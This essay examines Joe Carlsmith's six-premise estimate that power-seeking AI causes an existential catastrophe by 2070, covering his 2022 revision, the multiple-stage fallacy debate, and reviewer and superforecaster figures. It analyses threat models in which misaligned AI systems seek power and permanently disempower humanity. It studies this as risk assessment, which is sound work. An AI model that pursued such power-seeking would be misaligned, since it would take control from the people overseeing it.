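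The extra point or two is also slight evidence against back-fitting. If Carlsmith had adjusted the premises until the product looked right, he would not have needed to correct the product afterwards. Instead, he left the premises unchanged and made the correction openly.

The most useful check came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who assigned his own probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got an overall figure of 3 percent, as he reported in the Alignment Newsletter. He then decided his probability for the fourth premise was too low and raised the overall figure to about 4 percent. He said he differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies.

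Shah's 3 percent is some evidence that people working from the premises reach a low single-digit figure even without seeing Carlsmith's numbers. But Shah had given input on an earlier stage of the report, belonged to the same community and presumably knew the same published estimates. His correction also moved him closer to Carlsmith's total, and he may have noticed his mistake because of the comparison. The superforecasters who worked through the premises in 2023 were further removed from that community.

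### Doubts about the argument as a whole

Besides worrying about how his circle is selected, Carlsmith had a doubt about the story as a whole. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he had a background sense that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He tried to account for both doubts in his premise figures.

This makes the individual figures harder to interpret. Suppose that his reasoning about the steps gave him 10 percent, and that his general doubts then made him halve it. If he spread the discount evenly over the first five premises, 46 percent for one premise would become 40, and 75 percent for another would become 65. Readers would then see 40 percent for a premise whose written reasons support 46. Someone who replaced the 65 percent for premise 1 with their own forecast would unknowingly remove part of the discount.

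Readers can't tell from the report how large the discount was. A separate line for general doubts would have made the calculation less elegant, but readers could then have accepted or rejected those doubts separately.

### The three-premise version

In an appendix, Carlsmith reworked the argument into three premises, partly because he worried that many premises might lower the total. The first is again that APS systems become feasible, at 65 percent. The second is his original third premise, without the condition about strong incentives, at 35 percent. The third is that misaligned systems in use disempower humans severely enough to be an existential catastrophe, at 20 percent. The product is 4.6 percent.

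The drop from 40 to 35 percent makes sense, because a dangerous APS system is less likely to look attractive enough to use if nobody has a strong incentive to build such systems. The 80 percent chance of strong incentives contributes 80% × 40% = 32 percentage points. The remaining 3 points must come from the 20 percent of cases without strong incentives, which makes the probability in those cases 15 percent. Carlsmith never states this figure, but it fits his explanation.

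The totals are less consistent. Any future in which all six of the original premises are true also satisfies the three new ones, and the shorter version also covers some cases in which incentives are weak. Its total should therefore be at least the original's 5.1 percent, but it is 4.6. For the two versions to be consistent, the shorter version's last premise would need a probability of at least 22.6 percent. Among multiples of five, 20 percent gives a total of 4.6, which rounds to 5, and 25 percent gives 5.7, which rounds to 6.

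This gap is too small to affect anyone's view of the risk, and Carlsmith calls differences of this size noise. It may be weak evidence that he had the total in mind when he chose the 20 percent, or he may just have rounded down.

The agreement between the two versions is weak evidence against the objection that using six steps forces a low overall probability, because Carlsmith tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions and was by then used to the six premises. He still found the exercise somewhat helpful.

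He also gave two versions in terms of survival, one with three premises and one with six. Each figure is 100 minus the corresponding figure for catastrophe, so both versions had to give about a 95 percent chance of survival. A model built around survival from the start would be a stronger test. He thought splitting the argument into many more premises might also be valuable, but he didn't attempt it.

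### The revision of 2022

Carlsmith gave no reasons for the new total in the May 2022 note, but in the Harvard talk two months earlier he showed the 2021 probabilities and said that he had since raised them, "especially for premises two through five". He put the total above 10 percent but said he hadn't "really pinned down" his current estimates.

In 2022 Carlsmith had a rough total and could name the premises whose probabilities had changed, but he could not yet give figures for them. In 2021 he had presented the total as the product of the six probabilities, but in 2022 he had no settled figures to multiply. He may have done a rough calculation, or he may have judged the total directly and assumed that the middle premises must be higher. The second would be close to back-fitting, except that he never supplied the fitted numbers.

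Carlsmith's later summary of the argument doesn't include new premise probabilities either. He wrote the summary, which is less than half the length of the original report, for *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), and quoted its conclusion in a forum post, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. There he describes the premises in words and gives a number only for the total, which he puts at greater than 10 percent. He thinks it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents become feasible within his lifetime, and he expects strong incentives to build them. He finds it "quite plausible" that keeping them from seeking power will be difficult, and "plausible" both that people will use them anyway with catastrophic results and that attempts to correct the problem will fail.

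These words fit many sets of probabilities, but the total rules some out. If the first premise is still at 65 percent, the second at 80 and the last at 95, then premises 3, 4 and 5 need a geometric mean of at least 59 percent for the product to reach 10, up from 47 in 2021. So "plausible" here has to mean somewhat more likely than not, unless he has also raised his probabilities for the first two premises.

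In the talk he gave no evidence for his greater worry, but he mentioned two things that could have contributed to it. He was still concerned that the number of premises might be pushing his total down. He and his colleagues had also asked for reviews of his report, and some reviewers put the chance of doom by 2070 at 70 or 80 percent while others thought it very low. He said this disagreement disturbed him and that he was "hazily" taking it into account.

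Carlsmith doesn't say that either of these caused the revision. If the reviews did, the new total, like Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, partly reflects other people's totals. If he was correcting for the number of premises, he raised the total because he trusted the method less, not because of new facts about AI. Rapid progress in AI, an obvious reason to raise an estimate in 2022, bears most directly on the first premise, but he singled out the others.

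The revision may also be smaller than it looks. In his note in the section on probabilities, he describes the new figure as his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. The comparable figure for 2021 includes the extra point or two, so the rise is from 6 or 7 percent to something above 10. "Above 10" is a lower bound that could mean 11 percent or 25, although people tend to remember it as 10.

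In 2021 his estimate had varied with his mood from 1 to 10 percent. In the talk he said that it could now reach 40 percent or higher. Forty percent had been the top of his earlier range, which he got by choosing pessimistic values for every premise.

### Ways to double the total

Several changes to the premises' probabilities bring their product to about 10 percent. The first row below gives Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, and the other rows are illustrations.

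| Change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1% |
| Premises 1 and 2 certain | 100 | 100 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 9.9% |
| Premises 1 to 5 slightly higher | 75 | 92 | 46 | 75 | 46 | 95 | 10.4% |
| Premises 2 to 5 slightly higher | 65 | 95 | 48 | 77 | 48 | 95 | 10.4% |

The second row shows the product if APS systems are certain to be feasible and someone is certain to want to build them. That product is still just under 10 percent. Anyone who starts from Carlsmith's numbers and gets a total above 10 percent must therefore have raised the probability of at least one later premise or added some probability for scenarios outside the argument.

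In the third row, the probabilities of five premises rise by 6 to 12 points each, and no single change would surprise anyone who had read the reasons for the original figures.

The last row comes closest to what Carlsmith described in the talk because it leaves the first premise unchanged, but the other four then have to rise somewhat more. Even if he had become certain about incentives, premises 3, 4 and 5 would still have to rise to about 46, 75 and 46 percent to bring the total to 10 percent.

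An estimator could produce the last two rows by learning a little about each premise, or by deciding that 5 percent felt too low and nudging every probability up until the product looked right. Carlsmith would also have reached roughly the third row if he had halved a total of about 10 percent in 2021 because of general doubts, then removed that discount. We can't distinguish these explanations from the arithmetic alone. Only figures for each premise, with reasons for the changes, could have helped.

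A revision to a single premise would have been easier to assess. To double the total by changing only the third premise, Carlsmith would have had to raise it from 40 to 80 percent, and a reader could reasonably ask what he had learned in one year about building safe AI.

### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 change

In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that existing artificial agents worked in specific environments and couldn't learn, plan or communicate as humans do. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that write software, operate computers and work through long tasks with little supervision. This change bears directly on his first two premises.

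Agentic planning is the clearest case, since customers pay these systems to carry out plans. It is more debatable whether any of them already meets the full definition of an APS system. They would have to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, and understand well enough what they could gain from having it. But the first premise only requires that such systems become feasible by 2070, and with more than forty years left, 65 percent now looks too low.

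The second premise has gained support as well. Carlsmith's main doubt was that planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, in which case narrow systems would handle most tasks. Companies are now competing to build general agents, which is fairly direct evidence that they expect such agents to be profitable. Some doubt remains, because a business may want an agent that completes its assigned task but not one that thinks far ahead about its own position.

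If both premises rise to 90 percent and the rest stay at their 2021 values, the product is 8.0 percent. At 95 percent each it is 8.9 percent, and at 100 percent it is 9.9 percent. Adding Carlsmith's percentage point or two for other scenarios would raise the last figure to about 11 or 12 percent. But one of his examples was a system built out of curiosity despite weak incentives, and that case no longer applies if strong incentives are certain.

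A person can get from 5 to nearly 10 percent in this way without having heard of Ord's estimate or any other round figure, and without changing the probabilities they give to the most disputed premises. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that his numbers would go up for anyone who assumed that sufficiently advanced systems would be developed. Someone who had only an overall estimate of 5 percent would have no comparable way to work out how much the new agents should raise it.

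Learning only that the first two premises are true is no reason to change the later probabilities, which already assume them. But people have also learned when capable agents arrived. Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 3 covers every arrival date up to 2070, and one of his reasons for hope was that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems want. If APS systems come early, researchers have less time to prepare, and there are more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong. Both are reasons to raise the later probabilities.

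Early agents also give developers real systems to study, and failures by weaker systems can serve as warning shots. Carlsmith counted on such warnings when he put premise 4 no higher than 65 percent. How much they help depends on whether companies and governments act on them, so the same incident can lead one person to raise their probability for premise 4 and another to lower it.

Anyone who takes the first two premises as certain and arrives at a total of 20 percent must assign an average of about 60 percent to premises 3, 4 and 5. Carlsmith's 2021 figures for those premises were 40, 65 and 40, so the disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to build safe systems and how well people would recover from a disaster already under way.

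## Does the number of steps set the answer? Soares in 2021 and a dispute of 2025

Carlsmith worried that splitting his argument into six premises might have lowered his final probability. Some critics thought this was the report's main flaw and accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching a low probability by listing many steps and giving each a moderate probability. If they are right, his 5 percent estimate reflects his choice to use six premises more than it reflects anything about AI.

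### Nate Silver's six stages

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast about Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver gave him at best an even chance at each stage, and six even chances multiply to less than 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75 percent. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

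The 2 percent was not necessarily a mistake, since unlikely candidates do sometimes win. Arbital finds the more probable error in the later stages. A candidate who has won four times has shown that he is good at winning, and Silver's even chances for the last two stages didn't account for this. Replacing those two figures with the markets' single figure of 75 percent, and keeping the others, raises the total from 1.6 to 4.7 percent. But this doesn't prove that the total was too low, because someone could also keep it and conclude that the first four stages were harder than Silver thought, at about 38 percent each.

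An estimator may also treat a step as necessary when the event can happen without it. For example, Trump won so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the convention fight Silver listed as the sixth never happened. And because people tend to choose moderate probabilities, anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can keep adding stages. People who know about overconfidence are especially easy to mislead this way. To agree with the markets in March, a forecaster had to assign about 80 percent to one of the two remaining stages and 90 percent to the other, which sounds rash to anyone who has read how often 90 percent predictions fail. Yudkowsky advised never using the method.

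His other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a future society could revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability depend on the earlier ones. For instance, he had estimated the chance of the cryonics company going out of business only for futures in which society had not collapsed. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none with a probability above a fraction of a percent.

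He conceded some of the criticism. He agreed that nobody can fully imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and he thought this a reason to take such models less seriously. His first version had also included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. But he denied having been a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and that before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up. Setting that threshold in advance is a useful precaution because it leaves less room to reinterpret the answer afterwards.

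Kaufman also pointed out that businesses often use staged models. To predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, they estimate how many go on from each page to the next, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can check its estimates against the visitor counts for each page and correct them the following month. Nobody can do this for an AI takeover, so the success of sales forecasts is weak evidence that staged models can predict one.

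### One in 2^n

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, brought the charge against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argued that an estimator who tries to look reasonably uncertain will end up near even odds on each step. With n steps, the product is then about 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. This gives 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith's 5 percent is "strikingly close" to the geometric mean of these two figures (the square root of their product), 4.4 percent.

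That closeness is probably a coincidence. If Carlsmith had given every premise even odds, his six-premise version would have produced about 1.6 percent and his three-premise version about 12.5 percent. They actually produced 5.1 and 4.6 percent, with the shorter version lower. He had tried to make the two consistent, so their agreement doesn't show that the number of steps had no influence on him. But nothing in either calculation would move the answer towards the average of the two.

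The individual premises give Soares better support. Carlsmith put the second at 80 percent and the sixth at 95. He was less certain of the other four, which he put at 65, 40, 65 and 40 percent. These multiply to 6.8 percent. Putting all four at 50 percent would give 6.25, so his figures reduce the total by almost as much as having no opinion would. He gave reasons for the figures, and good reasons can lead to a probability near one half. But if a reader finds those reasons weak, much of the remaining case for 5 percent is the number of premises.

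Soares thought the solution was to let the later probabilities become extreme. If the first two stages of someone's story come true, whoever wrote it probably understood something, and the remaining stages deserve much more confidence. Done properly, this should stop people from lowering the total probability by splitting the story into more stages.

### Soares's two answers

Soares gave his own probabilities for both versions of Carlsmith's argument. For the three premises he chose 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He predicted that his answer would be lower with six premises. He then chose quickly, in multiples of five, and gave 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, for a product of 69 percent. He took the drop as a sign that he was making the mistake he was warning about.

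About half of the eight-point drop came from the premise that alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people want, is hard. He gave it 95 percent in the short version and 90 percent in the long one, although the question had barely changed. The rest came from splitting the short version's last premise, that misaligned systems in use would cause an existential catastrophe, into three. He gave these 95, 95 and 100 percent, which lowered the combined probability from 95 to 90 percent. To keep it at 95, he would have needed to give about 97.5 percent to each of the two premises he put at 95. Although Soares was on guard against the multiple-stage fallacy, he committed a small version of it by splitting a step and giving a part the probability that belonged to the whole.

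Still, doubling the number of steps lowered his total by only about a tenth. He and Carlsmith used the same steps in the three-premise version, yet his 77 percent is more than 15 times Carlsmith's figure. The number of steps can't explain that gap of some 70 points.

Soares is not an ideal test case, though, because extra steps lower the final probability only slightly for someone who is nearly certain of each, and much more for someone who gives each about a 50% chance.

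The two men disagree mainly about AI. Soares gives all six premises a higher probability than Carlsmith does, and two of them more than twice Carlsmith's. Soares gives a 90 percent chance that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, while Carlsmith gives 40. Soares gives a 95 percent chance that the damage grows until humanity has lost power, and Carlsmith again gives 40. Replacing just these two figures in Carlsmith's calculation with Soares's raises the total from 5.1 to 27 percent.

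The second figure rests on Soares's view that few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He therefore expects few warnings on that scale. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. His example was Covid-19, which cost ten trillion dollars, yet he did not expect governments to respond by stopping the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling", but he thought the reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were instructive too. He could easily imagine research bans after an AI attack that killed 50 million people. Soares agreed that such an attack might change minds, but thought it unlikely that an AI system would be able to kill that many people but not everyone.

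Carlsmith also wrote that he had been thinking about revising premise 5, because a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to complete disempowerment than he had assumed. He doesn't say that this led to his 2022 revision, but it is at least an argument about a particular step, which readers can assess.

People who agreed on how to divide the question could therefore still reach almost any answer. Dividing it the same way did help show where they disagreed. But Soares leans in the same direction on every premise, which suggests that his general view of the danger also influenced his judgment of each one. The same may be true of Carlsmith, who had found that his total could change tenfold with his mood.

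### Shared causes

Carlsmith answered the charge by saying that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone assessing this prediction should split it into its parts and expect the product of their probabilities to be tiny. When a story is less absurd, a direct estimate of its probability can hide how many things it also requires.

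He thought a good breakdown lists exactly as many separate requirements as the claim has. For AI, he considered three close to the minimum: advanced systems have to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it in time. A reasonable person can be unsure about each for largely unrelated reasons, so he did not accept that a three-premise version was artificially long.

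When several steps depend on one cause, he wanted to make that cause a premise. In the Trump case, the premise might be that Trump is an unusually effective campaigner. The estimator asks how likely that is, and then how likely the nomination is if it is true and if it is false.

An invented example shows the difference this can make. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous in some general way that makes each of three steps towards catastrophe 90 percent likely. Otherwise each step is 40 percent likely. Averaged over both cases, each step has a probability of 50 percent, and three of those multiply to 12.5 percent. The correct total is

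20% × 0.9³ + 80% × 0.4³ = 19.7%.

An estimator who conditions perfectly gets the same answer without naming the cause, by giving the steps probabilities of 50, 58 and 68 percent. The probabilities rise, as Soares said they should, because each step that happens makes the dangerous case more likely. But few people could arrive at 58 and 68 percent by intuition, and most would find it easier to judge the two cases separately.

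Carlsmith was less sure what the shared cause would be for AI. In reply to Soares's comments, he suggested very fast progress or a generally incompetent civilisation. But the difficulty of alignment seemed to him to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well people respond. His best candidate was that "Eliezer is right about stuff", in which case the pessimists would tend to be right about several premises at once.

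He even sketched an argument with two steps, that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about how likely doom then is. This would turn someone else's headline figure into a premise, but readers could see how much weight the estimator gives to MIRI's opinion. If an estimator spread the same deference over six premises, nobody could separate it from their own reasoning.

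Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive, but he thought the argument for survival was one of them, and he wanted Carlsmith to list what survival requires. He also doubted that Carlsmith's later probabilities were extreme enough to make up for the way Carlsmith had divided the question.

### Twelve reviewers, the same premises

Carlsmith published a table with the estimates of twelve people who had reviewed his report. They include the philosophers David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney, Ben Levinstein and David Wallace, the AI researchers Ben Garfinkel and Neel Nanda, and the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The other four are Soares, Leopold Aschenbrenner (who later worked at OpenAI), an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous computer scientist. Columns 1 to 6 give their probabilities for the premises, in percent.

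| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002% |
| Computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2% |
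| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5% |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12% |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65% |
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77% |

Soares's total is for the three-premise version. The others used the same six premises, and their answers range from about one in five million to 65 percent. The premises allow almost any total, so the number of steps can't explain why these people disagree.

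Nearly all of the reduction in Thorstad's figure comes from two premises, which he puts at 0.1 and 0.5 percent, so the low total does not result from a preference for moderate probabilities. If he had stopped after the third premise, his total would already have been below 0.02 percent. His review asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this claim is strong enough to support the case for an AI takeover. Readers may think he is far too confident, but he has published the reason for his low number.

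The median of the twelve totals is about 3 percent, not far from the 1.6 percent that six steps at 50 percent each would give. Several reviewers near the middle gave mostly moderate probabilities, so Soares's argument may well apply to them. The number of steps could therefore influence the typical answer, even though it doesn't explain why the answers differ so much.

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 44 percent, but his total estimate is 65 percent. He went higher because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought the pessimists deserved some deference. He could have raised the probabilities of a few premises until their product matched his total. Because he left the mismatch, readers can see that about 21 points of his estimate did not come from the six steps.

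Carlsmith's own numbers also seem to have influenced the reviewers. Four of them gave exactly his 80 percent for the second premise. Aschenbrenner repeated three of Carlsmith's figures, 80, 40 and 65, and reached a tenth of Carlsmith's total through the other three premises. The reviewers were commenting on a draft that contained these numbers, and a person with no objection to a figure may simply keep it. This is a reasonable way to show where one disagrees, but it means that a published breakdown provides six possible anchors instead of the one in a headline figure.

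### Was 80 percent too low?

In a later forum exchange, a critic mocked Carlsmith for having given only an 80 percent chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. By then several companies were trying. Another participant pointed out that Carlsmith's second premise requires strong incentives to build APS systems, not just an attempt to build any AI system that can plan.

This defender still thought that the report committed the multiple-stage fallacy, and he would have given the premise a probability of about 90 percent. A third participant offered to bet against even that figure, and proposed spending of more than a billion dollars a year as the test. The defender replied that he meant something much larger, when such systems become feasible. By then, he said, a different kind of AI might be more competitive, or machines that don't fit the definition might already have automated most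 of the economy. On reflection, he raised his estimate to about 95 percent.

Neither side could settle the matter by looking at company spending, because the report doesn't define "strong incentives" precisely. Two well-informed people could read the premise so differently that one considered it already true and the other had doubts, even though it had seemed simple enough to put a number on.

Changing the second premise has little effect on the total. Raising it to 90 percent and leaving the rest unchanged gives 5.8 percent, and raising it to 100 gives 6.4 percent. If 80 percent was misplaced modesty, it lowered Carlsmith's total by little more than one percentage point. The fallacy has a large effect only if there are several such errors in the same direction.

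### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The argument came up again in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog disputed the book's near-certainty in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He listed five things that might prevent a catastrophe and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

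| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Product of the failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut them down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

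His 2.6 percent covers misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. He added about 8 percent for AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. He considered even the lower figure alarming.

He had originally put the last failure at 70 percent, partly because he believed that an advanced AI system would need a data centre to run. When he learned that a personal computer might soon be enough, he changed the figure to 80 and gave his reason, which readers can check, in the post. That raised the product from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

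He also answered the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy in advance. He said he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier failures, and that the case differs from Trump's. A candidate who has won three stages will probably win the rest, but he didn't think misaligned AI systems could necessarily kill everyone, even if nobody got a warning. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of everything an argument needs.

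Bentham's Bulldog has another, weaker defence. He imagined someone who finds these questions too hard and gives every stage 50 percent. That person would get 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent, close to his own answer. But this is Soares's formula with n equal to five. The same person would get 12.5 percent with three stages and 0.4 percent with eight. If guessing 50 percent at every stage gives nearly the same total as answering the questions, the total is poor evidence that the answers are right.

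He used the same arithmetic against the book. He wrote that someone who sees a 90 percent chance of failure at every stage still gets only 59 percent overall, and that at 80 percent the answer is about one in three. A commenter objected that mistakes in those 90 percent judgements would be correlated. If each 90 percent already assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, 59 percent is correct. If it is the overall chance of failure at each stage, and the stages fail together, the total could be as high as 90 percent. The calculation is therefore a fair reply only to someone who estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed.

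### Harms's reply

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but thought that saying you condition on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it. He also thought Bentham's Bulldog had made all the errors on Yudkowsky's list.

His best example is the pair of stages about alignment. Bentham's Bulldog argued that better methods could succeed partly because developers can direct an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. But the stage about better methods assumes that ordinary training of this kind has already failed, so the same reason for hope reduces the total twice.

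Harms asked why the two stages were separate. Merging them leaves the product unchanged only if the merged stage has a 91 percent chance of success, since two 30 percent chances of failure multiply to 9 percent. But someone asked just once whether people will solve alignment in time might optimistically say 70 percent, which sounds as optimistic as Bentham's Bulldog was at each stage. The total would then be 8.6 percent, more than three times the original figure, so the way the question is divided could matter a great deal. Whether 91 or 70 percent is better depends on whether the advanced methods are likely to work where ordinary training has failed.

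Harms also applied his opponent's method of multiplying probabilities to the stage about near misses. He noted that several things have to go right for a shutdown to save humanity, and that if each has an 80 percent chance, all of them together have about one chance in three. He therefore considered the 60 percent estimate for this stage far too confident. Replacing it with one in three raises the total from 2.6 to about 4.3 percent. But MIRI's researchers distrust this method, and Harms was now using it to estimate the chance of survival. An optimist could reply that he had listed too many requirements and given each a middling probability.

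Soares had a sharper objection to taking an "outside view" of each stage, which means choosing a modest figure without studying the particular case. Someone could split survival into a hundred separate years and give each a 99 percent chance, assuming the earlier years went well. Those cautious-looking figures would imply a 63 percent chance of doom within the century. Modest figures can therefore produce a high estimate of doom as easily as a low one, depending on which outcome the estimator splits into stages.

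Harms reports that Bentham's Bulldog replied to some of this in private. He confirmed that the first stage has no deadline, so his 10 percent is the chance that nobody builds such systems until the very distant future, if ever. He conceded that the early models he had called friendly may have lacked agency rather than been nice. He also thought that the first murder by an AI system, or its first long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough warning to cause a shutdown. Harms credited him with acknowledging some mistakes and updating his post.

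The dispute about stages then turned partly to other people's overall estimates. Harms argued that Bentham's Bulldog, by his own standards, "should be closer to Toby Ord than to the average thinker". This was a fair point, because Bentham's Bulldog had admitted that the future is hard to predict and that people he respects are much more worried than he is. He had listed Ord at about 10 percent, the researcher Carl Shulman at 20, and Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander at about a third. He had also observed that even a small chance that a high estimate is right should raise a low one. If there is a 90 percent chance that the right figure is 1 percent, a 2 percent chance that it is 30 percent, and an 8 percent chance that it is zero, the average is 1.5 percent.

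He had two reasons for not moving further. He thought that deferring to worried experts about earlier dangers would have served people badly, and the people with the highest estimates seemed to him to hold unusual views on many of the separate questions. Still, he didn't consider a figure near 30 percent completely unreasonable.

Ord's number can't simply replace his, however, because it assumes only a 50 percent chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, while Bentham's Bulldog gives a 90 percent chance that such AI arrives at some point. If he adopted Ord's one-in-five chance of losing control of it, his total would be 18 percent, not 10. To reach 10 percent by changing only the two alignment stages, he would have to raise the chance of failure in each from 30 to about 59 percent. Unless he had found new reasons to doubt alignment research, those higher figures would reflect his respect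 for Ord, and readers couldn't tell that from his table.

Harms suggested a minimum of 5 percent for the chance of doom, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, and called anyone who goes lower "either overconfident or uninformed". He gave no calculation for this minimum. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply 2.9 percent on the same assumption.

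## Superforecasters on the same six premises, 2023

Most of the twelve reviewers who put numbers on Carlsmith's premises were philosophers or people who already worked on AI. Open Philanthropy also wanted estimates from superforecasters, who are selected for accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. It gave a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Philip Tetlock co-founded, to have superforecasters review the report.

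The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1 percent, a fifth of Carlsmith's 2021 figure. Their estimate was lower even though they gave his first three premises higher probabilities than he did.

### What the participants had seen

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report separately. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. They completed almost the same survey as the earlier reviewers, according to Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021, updated after the project). The earlier form, as seen in Ben Garfinkel's completed copy, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described some of the claims as "imprecisely operationalized" and asked only for a loose sense of how likely they were.

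Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team and challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined the original 21. Everyone had a last chance to update in May 2023, and the final medians use each person's latest forecast. The 1 percent figure therefore reflects the larger group's forecasts after discussion.

The participants had almost certainly seen Carlsmith's own numbers. Open Philanthropy says the report they reviewed included his predictions, and that they would make their own for the same questions. Carlsmith also gives his 5 percent total in the introduction to the public version, followed directly by the May 2022 note raising it above 10 percent. Good Judgment could have handed out a copy without the figures, but Open Philanthropy doesn't suggest that it did. The earlier reviewers knew his figures too. In *Alignment report reviewer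 questions*, Garfinkel remarks that Carlsmith's estimate is closer to Garfinkel's own than to those of the most pessimistic analysts.

If everyone saw Carlsmith's numbers, there is no unexposed group to compare the superforecasters with. The remaining test is whether their answers cluster around his, and in the first round they mostly didn't. Fifteen of the 21 put the total below 1 percent, and 8 of their 125 answers on individual premises matched his exactly. Among the earlier reviewers, 9 of 64 answers matched, leaving out Soares, whose total was for the three-premise version. Exact matches are a crude test, though, and the superforecasters might have gone even lower if they hadn't seen his 5 percent.

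### The medians beside Carlsmith's

All figures in the table are percentages. The last row multiplies the six figures above it.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65 | 67.5 | 80 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40 | 50 | 58 |
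| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40 | 13.5 | 5 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 76.5 | 40 |
| Total given | 5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In the final round, the superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, about a fiftieth of his 25 percent. They thought it more likely than he did that the world would build AI systems that are hard to make safe, but far less likely that this would end in humanity's permanent defeat.

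The two sides are still close after the fourth premise. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 10 percent chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's figures imply 13.5 percent. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise, which Carlsmith puts at 40 percent and the superforecasters put at 5. Using his figure for that premise would raise their product from 0.2 to 1.7 percent.

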